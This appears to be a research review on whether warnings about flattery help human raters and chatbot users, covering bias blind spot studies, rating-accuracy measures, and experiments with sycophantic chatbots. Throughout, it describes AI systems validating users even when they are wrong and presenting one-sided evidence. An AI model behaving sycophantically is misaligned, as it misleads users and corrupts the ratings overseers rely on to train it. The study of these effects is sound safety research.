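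A lower score on a halo index doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, because good qualities often go together. Suppose a rater scores AI answers for accuracy, clarity and completeness. A capable model tends to do well on all three and a weak one badly, so even a perfect rater's scores would rise and fall together. A halo index would treat this as bias, and a rater who spread the scores out to avoid it would look less biased but be less accurate. In *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations*, raters whose scores showed more halo were more accurate on two measures. A later review, *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), concluded that researchers had not managed to separate real halo from illusory halo, and called for a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

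Agreement with users could mislead an auditor in the same way. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers may have preferred agreeable answers partly because they noticed that the user was right, and a warning that reduced this preference might make their judgments worse.

Controlled audits can still be useful despite Murphy and Balzer's result because, unlike a halo index, they do not rely on patterns in ordinary ratings. But neither an audit nor a drop in the errors that rater training targets can show whether raters notice more mistakes after a warning.

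### Scores and pairwise choices

Raters often give scores instead of accepting or rejecting answers, and an obvious test is to compare the average scores of correct and wrong answers. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) explains why this comparison can mislead. Higham had marked essays in Canada, where the average was about 70%, and after moving to Britain had to bring the average down to about 62%. He still saw the good essays as good and the poor ones as poor, but gave them different marks.

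The gap between the average ratings of true and false items is also an unreliable measure of judgment. Higham and colleagues modelled ratings on a seven-point scale, holding people's ability to tell true news from fake news fixed. True items scored 1.0 point higher than fake ones when people used the scale evenly, and 2.2 points higher when they used mostly ones and sevens. A warning that only encouraged raters to give extreme scores could therefore appear to double their discernment.

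They recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which uses only the order of the scores. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect discrimination gives 100%. In their model, AUC hardly changed with how people used the scale. It also needs weaker assumptions than d′, which separates discrimination from leniency only if impressions of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Researchers cannot check that condition from accept-or-reject data.

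General leniency matters less when raters choose between two answers, because they cannot accept both. If one answer is correct and the other wrong, the share of correct choices directly measures how well raters tell them apart, provided that they do not favour one position on the screen. With the d′ values in the worked example, raters would choose correctly about 82% of the time before the warning and 77% after it.

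### What a fair test needs

The test needs answers whose correctness is already known, such as solved maths problems, code with a full set of tests, or factual questions that experts have checked. The wrong answers should be real mistakes made by a current model, since planted errors may be too easy to spot.

It also needs flattering answers that are right as well as flattering answers that are wrong, and plain answers of both kinds. Suppose half the answers in the worked example were flattering. The overall figures could then break down as follows:

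| Answers | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, before | 95% | 65% | −1.02 |
| Plain, before | 85% | 35% | −0.33 |
| Flattering, after | 70% | 30% | 0.00 |
| Plain, after | 80% | 40% | −0.29 |

Subtracting the threshold for flattering answers from the threshold for plain ones measures bias towards flattery. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes a similar measure for people's bias towards statements for or against vaccination. Here the difference is 0.69 before the warning and −0.29 after it. The raters have overcorrected and now hold flattering answers to a stricter standard than plain ones. A test containing only flattering mistakes would have shown only that acceptance fell from 65% to 30%.

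Pairs need the same balance. In the choice model, suppose the correct answer leads by 1 on quality and flattery adds 0.8. Raters choose correctly 86% of the time when the correct answer is the flattering one and 55% when the wrong answer is. If a warning reverses the boost to −0.8, the two figures swap, and overall accuracy stays at 70% when both kinds of pair are equally common. A perfect correction would make both figures 73%.

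Some raters, chosen at random, should get no warning. Comparing only the same people before and after a warning can make practice or fatigue look like an effect of the warning. Factory inspectors, for example, often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov say the usual cause is a change in leniency. The unwarned group should read something neutral of similar length and judge the same answers. Both groups should also be told the same thing about how the company will use their ratings. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite evidence that annotators often change their choices when they believe those choices will shape a learning system.

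Paid raters may work for months, so an effect that fades by the next day is of little use. The researchers should repeat the test after days or weeks, with new answers and no reminder. They should also measure what raters do rather than how alert they feel. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) recommends behavioural measures alongside self-reports, and describes the changes that followed a two-hour school workshop as short-term.

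A small study can easily detect the apparent benefit and miss the loss of discrimination. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 50% to 35% in the share of wrong answers accepted, each group needs to make about 170 judgments of wrong answers. To have the same chance of detecting the fall in d′ from 1.28 to 1.06, each group needs to make about 1,300 judgments of wrong answers and 1,300 of correct ones. Both figures assume independent judgments, so a test in which each rater judges many answers needs more judgments.

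### Comparing people with the model, and the labels with what they train

Overseers' results should also be compared with a policy of accepting every answer. If 75% of the answers are correct, this policy is right 75% of the time. The raters in the worked example do better than that before the warning (80%) and worse after it (72.5%). If 90% of the answers are correct, they do worse than the policy both times. This comparison matters especially when participants know that the model is usually right, since they can then score well without checking anything. According to earlier work summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), teams of people and AI systems frequently do worse than the AI system alone.

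The comparison can also show that a warning targets the smaller problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from it, while wrong AI advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Those teams had more to gain from using good advice than from becoming more suspicious. Accepting everything is not an option for training data, because a reward model can't learn which answers are better from identical labels.

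Where possible, the researchers should train a separate reward model on each group's labels and test both on the same new answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show why this step is useful. Their participants learned how a simulated delivery vehicle earned points, then compared pairs of short routes. One group learned to choose the route that had collected more points. A second group learned to also consider how well placed the vehicle was at the end, and a control group learned neither method. Each group had 10 people, and each person judged 50 pairs.

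Both trained groups followed their method more closely than the control group did, but only the group that considered the vehicle's final position produced labels that were clearly more useful for training. Reward functions learned from that group's labels produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's labels. The labels of the group that counted only points led to comparatively poor driving. The groups were small and the task was very different from judging chatbot answers, but the experiment shows that an intervention can change labels as intended without improving what a system learns from them.

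Tests of the finished language model should also check for overcorrection. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) does this with 1,000 cases in which a model had first answered wrongly. A simulated user then tentatively suggested the right answer, and the researchers counted how often the model accepted it. A model that resisted every suggestion would pass an ordinary sycophancy test but fail this one. A model can also resist by hedging. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), instructions against sycophancy reduced several kinds of switches to wrong answers, but sometimes made the models more uncertain.

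### When there is no correct answer

Many prompts, such as a request for comments on a business plan, have no answer key, but the average judgment of experts can substitute for one. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, 14 expert judges scored people performing two jobs. The researcher treated the experts' average scores as "true scores" and measured 146 student raters against them. The experts agreed closely, with a median correlation of .97.

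Experts can share a bias too, so experts judging AI answers need some advantage over the raters, such as more time, access to sources, or a version of the conversation without the user's opinion. They should also give their judgments separately before discussing them, so that a confident colleague does not sway the rest.

Another method requires agreement only on which of two answers is better, not on how good either one is. The researchers take a good answer and make a clearly worse version, for instance by deleting the sentence that names the plan's serious flaw. They then add flattery to the better version in half of the pairs and to the worse version in the other half. This way, they can measure how well raters recognize the better answer separately from how much flattery biases them. However, the test covers only the flaws that the researchers thought of, which may not be the ones that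 get past raters after training.

Experts sometimes cannot agree on how to rank answers even after discussion, for example when they disagree about how warmly a model should respond to someone recently bereaved. A test can then show that a warning changed raters' choices, but not that it improved them. The company has to decide what kind of answer it wants before anyone can call the raters' preference a bias.

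## Why people rarely apply a warning to themselves

A warning about flattery can improve a rater's choices only if the rater applies it to the answer they are rating. Many people accept that a bias is common but still assume that their own judgment is free of it. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people.

### Seeing bias in other people

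Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, used three surveys to measure whether people see themselves as less biased than others. The surveys described each bias neutrally, as an "effect" or "tendency". One of the biases was taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. In the first survey, 24 Stanford students rated how strongly they showed eight biases, and how strongly the average American did, on a scale from 1 to 9. On average, they gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

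Students at a selective university might justifiably expect to reason better than the average American, so in the second survey 30 students compared themselves with their classmates instead. The gap was smaller but did not disappear (5.05 against 5.85).

The students rated themselves as no less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking, or underestimating how long a task will take. People eventually notice these faults in themselves. In the third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport rated themselves as less prone than the other travellers there to biases that people seldom notice in themselves, but equally prone to those that people eventually notice.

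The biases that are hard to notice were mostly also embarrassing, so Pronin and colleagues could not tell which quality led people to see less bias in themselves than in others. A preference for flattering answers is probably both hard to notice and embarrassing, because it has no obvious consequence, such as a missed deadline, to alert the rater, and few people would enjoy admitting to it.

### What people said after reading about the bias

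Pronin and colleagues also tested whether people would recognise a bias they had just shown. They asked 91 students to compare themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and estimated how they would rate on the most accurate and objective measures available.

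Only 19 of the 79 students thought that objective measures would rate them less favourably. Most of the others said that their ratings were accurate, and a few said that they had been too modest. Some of them were presumably right, since many people are better than average. But if only about half of the 91 students were above average, at least 33 of the 79 had overrated themselves, and at least 14 of those denied it.

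In the next experiment, 20 pairs of students took a test of "social intelligence" and received invented results. One member of each pair was told they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the successful student thought the test more valid than the unsuccessful one did. All the students then read that some people trust tests more when they do well on them, and rated how much their own score had influenced their opinion of the test and how much their partner's score had influenced their partner's. Students in those 15 pairs acknowledged some influence on themselves but saw more in their partner, with average ratings of 3.57 and 4.30 on a scale from 1 to 7.

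Two raters who disagree about a flattering answer may react the same way, each taking the disagreement as a sign of the other's bias. However, in both experiments, people received a description of the bias only after they had made their judgments. The results show how rarely a description makes people recognise a bias in hindsight, but not whether an earlier description would have changed their judgments.

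### Looking inward and finding nothing

The leading explanation of the blind spot is that people judge whether others are biased by looking at their behaviour, but judge themselves by searching their own thoughts and memories. Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, found that participants relied more on introspection than on behaviour when assessing their own bias, but not when assessing other people's.

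People who search their own thinking for bias usually find none, because they cannot observe most of the processes that produce their judgments. A rater who has just chosen a flattering answer may remember that it was clear and covered the main points, but will not remember the praise making those points seem better than they were. The rater therefore sincerely concludes that the praise had no effect.

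An experiment on the halo effect shows how wrong such conclusions can be. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian college instructor who spoke English with an accent. In one version he was warm and respectful towards his students, and in the other he was cold and distrustful. The students then rated how much they liked him and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

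Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. They split the same way on his mannerisms, and his accent irritated far more students in the cold version. To check whether he had looked friendlier in one interview, Nisbett and Wilson showed both versions without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both.

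When asked whether their liking for him had affected these ratings, most students said it had not. Other students were asked instead whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said these features had made them like him less, when in fact liking him less had lowered their ratings of the features. In interviews afterwards, most students stuck to their denials. One said, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance".

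Raters who score several qualities separately could make the same mistake. An answer's warmth might raise their scores for accuracy and completeness, and they might then cite its accuracy as the reason they liked it. Something similar may have happened to the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study, who reported more factual errors in answers that had been written for a different prompt.

Nisbett and Wilson questioned people only after the ratings. In *The Halo Effect Revisited: Forewarned Is Not Forearmed* (1981), Wetzel, Wilson and Kort told participants about the halo effect beforehand, and the participants still showed it.

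### Does a larger blind spot make people harder to help?

People differ in how much less biased than others they believe themselves to be. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) built a 14-item scale to measure this. For each bias, people rate from 1 to 7 how prone they and the average American are to it, and their score is the average difference between the two ratings. The researchers then used the scale to predict how people would respond to advice and to a short text about a bias.

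In the first of these experiments, 178 people estimated the weights of 30 household objects from pictures and dimensions. After each estimate, they saw another person's guess and could revise their own. People with small blind spots moved about 22% of the way towards the other person's guess on average, and people with large ones about 16%. The difference is modest, but it suggests that people who think others are more biased than themselves rely less on their advice.

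The second experiment is closer to a warning. Some of the 297 participants read a short text that described the fundamental attribution error, the mistake of explaining someone's behaviour by their personality when the situation explains it better. The text gave examples and told readers to acknowledge the importance of situations. Other participants read about an unrelated study. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to provoke the error.

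People who read the text made about 30% fewer errors on average, so a few sentences can help. The benefit was smaller for people with larger blind spots, and it was not statistically significant for those with a blind-spot score above 2.55. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot may be a barrier to reducing bias. People score that high only if they rate the average American more than two and a half points worse than themselves on a seven-point scale, so the barrier probably affects a minority.

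Their statistical model also allows a different explanation, which is that people with large blind spots improved less because they had fewer errors to correct. Among people who read the unrelated text, each extra point on the blind spot scale went with about 14% fewer errors, while the size of the blind spot made almost no difference among those who read about the error.

### Three explanations compared

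That result could mean that people who claim to be less biased are right. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested this explanation and two others with 1,057 participants. They confirmed that people tend to rate themselves as less biased than others. In their first experiment, people rated the average respondent's bias at 4.73 out of 7 and their own at 4.20.

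In the second experiment, participants also completed tasks designed to provoke six of the biases. People who scored higher on tests of reasoning had slightly larger blind spots, but this was not because they were less biased. People who claimed more immunity to a bias did not show reliably less of it, except for the halo effect. Mandel and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that the blind spot reflects accurate self-knowledge.

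The researchers found only weak support for the introspection account. Participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, even when judging themselves, although the difference was smaller than when they judged others. The degree to which they favoured introspection for themselves explained only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots. The method may partly explain these weak results, since the researchers asked participants to report their own mental strategies, and Nisbett and Wilson had shown how unreliable such reports can be.

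The third explanation is that the survey's wording suggests the answers. A typical question begins by stating that people show a bias, so participants who rate the average person as biased are repeating what they have just read. The statement doesn't establish whether any particular participant has the bias. As this explanation predicts, 74% of participants in the first experiment placed others above the middle of the scale, while 50% placed themselves there. Ratings of others also varied less than self-ratings, but this is weaker evidence because individuals actually differ more than averages do.

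One of the Stanford surveys also fits this explanation. The students rated their parents as less biased than the average American, and about as biased as themselves. People seem less convinced by a general statement about people when they apply it to someone they know well.

Survey wording would not explain why Nisbett and Wilson's students denied an influence that had just changed their ratings, since nobody had asked them to compare themselves with an average person. If the blind spot is mostly a product of survey wording, it may matter little outside surveys. Even then, a rater can believe a general warning such as "Raters tend to favour flattering answers" without drawing any conclusion about their own choices.

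### When agreement looks like objectivity

A warning might also ask raters to look for bias in the AI system's answers, but people seem to find it mainly in answers that disagree with them. In three experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people talked with chatbots, mostly about political issues. They viewed chatbots that validated their opinions as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased.

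In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o about gun control or, in a control group, about cats and dogs. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to affirm the user's perspective and another to question it, and gave a third no instructions. The second experiment used GPT-5 and three other political topics.

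Participants were partly right to see the disagreeable chatbot as biased, because it had instructions to take the other side. But they mistakenly regarded the agreeable one as neutral, when it had equally strong instructions to take their side. People who think their own opinions are objective will naturally see agreement as a sign of objectivity. Psychologists call this belief in one's own objectivity naive realism, and Pronin and colleagues describe it as a source of the blind spot.

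Paid raters may have no opinion of their own to defend. But when they agree with the user, a general instruction to watch for bias could make things worse by leading them to mark down answers that correct the user. Rathje and colleagues did not test this.

Their third experiment also suggests that a warning about flattery alone could miss part of the problem. It compared chatbots that offered facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. Validation made conversations more enjoyable, but one-sided facts were the main reason people's opinions became more extreme and more certain. A rater watching for compliments could easily overlook an answer that flatters users by presenting only the evidence on their side.

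### Four conditions for correcting a bias

In a 1994 review, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what a person must do to remove an unwanted influence from a judgment. They must notice the influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust. A rater comparing the two answers about the business plan would have to meet all four conditions:

1. **Notice it.** The rater has to suspect that praise is making the flattering answer look better. A warning tells them that this can happen, but they still have to recognise flattery when they see it. "Your pricing section is unusually thoughtful" may look like a fair comment.
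2. **Want to correct it.** A warning implies that the company wants raters to ignore flattery. Someone who thinks that the praise has not affected them still has no reason to change their choice, and neither does someone who considers encouragement part of a good answer.
3. **Know its direction and size.** "Raters tend to favour flattering answers" gives the direction. It doesn't say how much this rater favours them, or how much the praise in this particular answer matters.
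4. **Be able to adjust.** The rater can easily choose the plain answer, but cannot read the flattering one again as if the praise were missing. If praise has made the flaw in the plan seem minor, the rater has to correct an impression of quality that already feels like a fact.

A typical warning therefore meets part of the first condition, perhaps some of the second and half of the third. A desire to be accurate does not make up for the rest. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, cite an experiment in which students saw an advertisement during a pleasant or neutral programme. Even students who had a reason to think carefully about the product liked it more when they were in a pleasant mood, because the mood gave them more favourable thoughts about it.

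Not knowing the size of a bias matters most when a rater tries to correct for it. In the business-plan example, flattery's boost is 0.8. A rater who subtracts 0.2 still chooses the flattering answer more often than not, while one who subtracts 1.6 becomes as biased against flattery as they were in favour of it.

This may help explain why experiments with warnings have had conflicting results. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), wrote that telling people about a bias in advance had produced "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects". In some studies people corrected the bias fully, in others they corrected too little or too much, and in others nothing changed.

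### Correcting a bias that was not operating

People who cannot detect a bias in themselves can still correct for it by following a rule, just as a driver might leave early because traffic is often bad. But they may apply the rule when it isn't needed. Petty and colleagues tested this with a speaker who flattered his readers.

In their first experiment, 120 students at Ohio State University read an interview with a college official who had previously worked at a rival university. He either praised Ohio State's students at the rival's expense or did the opposite. The students then read his speech, which gave either strong or weak arguments for a compulsory exam before graduation. Before giving their opinions of the exam, half read an instruction not to let "non-speech factors", such as their opinion of the speaker, influence their ratings.

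The table gives their average support for the exam in standardised units, where zero is the overall average.

| | Speaker who praised the students | Speaker who criticised them |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Instruction to correct | −0.07 | 0.23 |

Without the instruction, students tended to support the exam more when the speaker had praised them. With the instruction, this preference slightly reversed, mostly because students became more favorable to the critical speaker. The drop in support for the flattering speaker was not statistically significant.

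The instruction changed how students treated the speaker, but it did not make them better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Strong arguments won more support than weak ones, and the size of this difference did not depend reliably on whether students had read the instruction.

The second experiment included students who were thinking carefully about the speech. Without an instruction, the speaker's likability had no effect on them. When Petty and colleagues told such students to correct for likability, the dislikable speaker became more persuasive than the likable one, because the students had corrected for a bias that was not affecting them.

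Some raters may have no bias toward flattery to correct. The people Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited on Prolific split about evenly between sycophantic and plain versions of the same answers. Suppose a warning leads unbiased raters to subtract 0.8 from the score of every flattering answer. When the flattering answer is better by 0.5, the warning would cut the share of raters who choose it from 62% to 43%, so most would choose the worse answer.

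These students got more than a general warning. Just before they gave their opinions, they were told that the speaker might influence them and were asked to disregard him. A rater who reads a general warning and then judges hundreds of answers over the next several days may not correct for bias at all.

### Fischhoff's four strategies

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed four ways of reducing bias in 1982. As Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, list them, they run from warning people that a bias may occur, through describing its direction and giving feedback, to training with extensive coaching. In a rating programme they might look like this:

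| Strategy | What the rater reads or does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of a possible bias | "The style of an answer can bias your ratings." | A reason to look for a bias |
| Describe its direction | "Raters tend to score answers too high when they praise the user." | Which way to adjust |
| Give feedback | "In 100 pairs with the same content, you chose the flattering version 69 times." | Evidence about this rater, and an estimate of size |
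| Train with coaching | The rater practises on new pairs, with feedback and advice after each one. | Practice in adjusting by the right amount |

Warnings in rating programmes cover the first two rows. According to Yoon and colleagues, giving people only information can work, but the most effective methods appear to include personal feedback and more extensive coaching. Scopelliti and colleagues cite related work in which feedback and training reduced the blind spot by up to 39%.

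On the introspection account, feedback has the advantage of giving raters the kind of evidence they already use to judge other people, a record of behaviour, so they don't have to find the bias in their own thoughts. However, the record needs to be long enough. Even when a rater has chosen the flattering version in 69 of 100 matched pairs, the true boost they give flattery could plausibly lie between about 0.4 and 1.3. Feedback based on ten pairs would give them almost no idea how far to adjust.

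## What happened when raters and users were warned

Most experiments on warnings have tested chatbot users rather than paid raters. In some of these experiments, a short warning made a chatbot's political arguments much less persuasive. In the most direct test with a flattering chatbot, warnings made people trust it less but did not clearly change what they concluded about their own behaviour. A likely reason for the difference is that the political chatbots argued against people's opinions, while the flattering one agreed with them.

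### A banner about flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recruited people who had been through a dispute, for example because they had excluded someone or made someone uncomfortable. Each person discussed the dispute with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and not to suggest steps such as apologising unless the user asked about them. They took this setting from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, in which sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were in the right.

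All 2,610 people in the final sample talked to the same sycophantic model. The groups differed only in the banner that stayed above the chat:

- One group saw no banner.
- The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact banner repeated that warning and added that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

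The basic banner had no detectable effect. The sycophancy and impact banners made people slightly more wary of the chatbot, and people who saw them said they were less likely to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues report the changes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Moral trust in the chatbot fell by 0.18 with the sycophancy banner and 0.16 with the impact banner. Trust in its performance fell by 0.11 with either banner, as did its perceived objectivity. These shifts are small. With a d of 0.18, the average warned participant had less moral trust in the chatbot than about 57% of the unwarned participants did.

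The researchers then asked participants whether their own behaviour in the dispute had been right or wrong, and how willing they were to repair the conflict, for instance by apologising. A helpful warning would make participants less convinced they were right and more willing to repair the conflict. The table shows each banner's effect compared with no banner, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

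| Banner | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Every interval includes zero, so none of these effects is statistically significant. But a small real effect can easily fail to reach significance, so before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 0.15 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. They would count a result as support for "no meaningful benefit" only if its interval excluded a helpful effect that large.

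Only two of the six results pass this test: willingness to repair with the basic banner and with the impact banner. The intervals for the other four reach or exceed 0.15. For belief in being right, the experiment does not rule out a benefit of up to about 0.2 from the sycophancy warnings.

Combining the two groups that read about sycophancy gives a more precise, though still rough, estimate. The average effect was about −0.085 on belief in being right (interval −0.18 to 0.01) and about 0.03 on willingness to repair (interval −0.07 to 0.12). The warnings may therefore have slightly weakened people's belief that they were right, but they probably did not make people much more willing to apologise. The estimated fall in that belief is also close to the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity, so the warnings may have changed people's views of the chatbot and of themselves by more similar amounts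 than the paper's title suggests.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from another 2026 experiment, by Marvel and Ju. Warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produced in political discussions.

### Why distrust might not be enough

One of three explanations Ibrahim and colleagues offer is that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while sycophancy works partly through feelings. Participants felt just as understood, validated and cared for with the warnings as without them. The researchers also cite earlier work suggesting that flattery between people can influence behaviour even when the recipient knows it is insincere.

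People may also accept the warning as true of users in general but not of themselves, as research on the bias blind spot would predict. Finally, a label might make people feel they understand how the system works, and other studies have linked that feeling to greater reliance on AI advice. The experiment did not test any of these explanations. The unchanged feelings fit the first explanation, but they do not show that the feelings caused people's opinions of the dispute.

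Even someone who takes the warning seriously may not know how far to discount the chatbot's agreement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user who suspects sycophancy but is unsure how strong it is. After each reply, the user updates their beliefs about both the question under discussion and how sycophantic the chatbot is. Such users still sometimes became confident in something false, though much less often than users with no suspicion. A very sycophantic chatbot could be easier to resist than a less sycophantic one, because the user quickly noticed the sycophancy.

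A simpler calculation shows why the amount of sycophancy matters. Suppose an honest chatbot agrees with true claims 80% of the time and with false ones 20% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot sometimes agrees regardless of the truth and otherwise behaves like the honest one. A user who starts out undecided about a false claim assumes that the chatbot agrees regardless half the time. Each agreement then multiplies the user's odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and ten agreements in a row leave the user 98% certain. If the chatbot actually agrees regardless 90% of the time, ten agreements justify only 65% certainty, and it would agree with a false claim ten times in a row about 43% of the time. The users in the published model do better than this user because they revise their estimate of the chatbot's sycophancy as they go.

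Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide some evidence about people who were already concerned. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the final decision.

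The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. But talking to it pulled people away from their leanings, and the average gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the gap would grow. The chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with correct answers. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that its useful information generally outweighed its sycophancy. When they told it to help people feel confident in their leanings, the gap no longer shrank significantly.

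At the end of the study, participants said what they saw as the downsides of AI. Those who named sycophancy or flattery responded to the chatbot's advice in much the same way as everyone else. This is weak evidence about warnings, because the researchers did not assign the concern at random and asked about it only after the decisions. Still, it gives no sign that people who know about sycophancy are better at allowing for it. A warning could also do harm if it led people to ignore the chatbot, because they would lose information that was improving their decisions.

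### When the chatbot argues against people

Warnings have worked better against open persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. In one, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot tried to change their minds by arguing against their starting position, or for a randomly chosen side if they started near the middle of the scale.

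Before the conversation, some participants read four short sentences warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%).

The size of the effect depends on how the results are averaged. Unwarned people's opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the warning's effect in points instead of percentages, it was 2.1 points, about a quarter of that movement. The two averages presumably weight the topics differently. By either measure, a warning of a few sentences made a clear difference. Participants' general trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

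However, these experiments measured how much people changed their views, not whether their views became more accurate. Orchinik and Rand chose issues on which both sides have reasonable arguments, and they say future work should find ways to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 people who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view over three rounds. Some participants had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

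The strongest message made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. After reading it, 22% of participants gave up the misconception completely, compared with 34% of those who saw no message. Those who read it kept paying attention, wrote more and argued harder. If the economists are right, the message left more people with a false belief.

In both sets of experiments, the warned participants stayed closer to their original opinions. This may explain why warnings have worked less well against sycophancy. Someone who distrusts a chatbot that disagrees with them can simply keep their opinion, but when the chatbot agrees with them, they still need a reason to doubt themselves, and the warning does not provide one. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same warning for both kinds of chatbot. The choice of topic alone does not seem to explain the difference, because Marvel and Ju also studied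 political discussions.

### Good advice and bad advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested a disclaimer on both good and bad advice with 400 people recruited online. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Accurate answers earned a bonus both times.

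For one group, each piece of advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another group saw the advice with the words the model had been least certain about highlighted in colour. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Advice shown with | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
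|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |

With the disclaimer, people followed less of the wrong advice and no less of the correct advice. They got better at telling the two apart, and their threshold for accepting advice hardly changed. Highlighting mainly made people stricter, so they rejected more wrong advice but also seemed to reject more correct advice.

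The disclaimer result is encouraging but fragile. It comes from two questions and about 100 people per group. Bo and colleagues' main measure, the ratio of correct advice followed to wrong advice followed, improved on the logic questions (p = .04), but they tested three remedies on two tasks, which makes a chance finding more likely. The disclaimer did not improve this ratio for the jars, and it did not significantly raise people's final accuracy on the logic questions.

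By contrast, Puppart and Aru's longer text about ChatGPT had led students to ignore correct advice more often. The results could differ because Bo and colleagues' disclaimer appeared next to every answer, because it told people to verify the answer, or because their participants had their own answers to check it against.

### What a warning should name

Labels from fact-checkers are among the best arguments for warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues cite 2024 research by Martel and Rand, who found that these labels reduce both belief in false content and sharing of it, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. But unlike a warning about bias, a fact-check label tells readers that a particular claim is false, so they do not have to find the error or decide how far to adjust.

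A rating programme could do the same by telling raters, for example, that the second paragraph of an answer misquotes its source. Somebody would first have to check the answer. That might be worthwhile for a small set of important answers, or if software could do the checking. This kind of warning would not help with errors nobody has found yet, such as those evaluators missed in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

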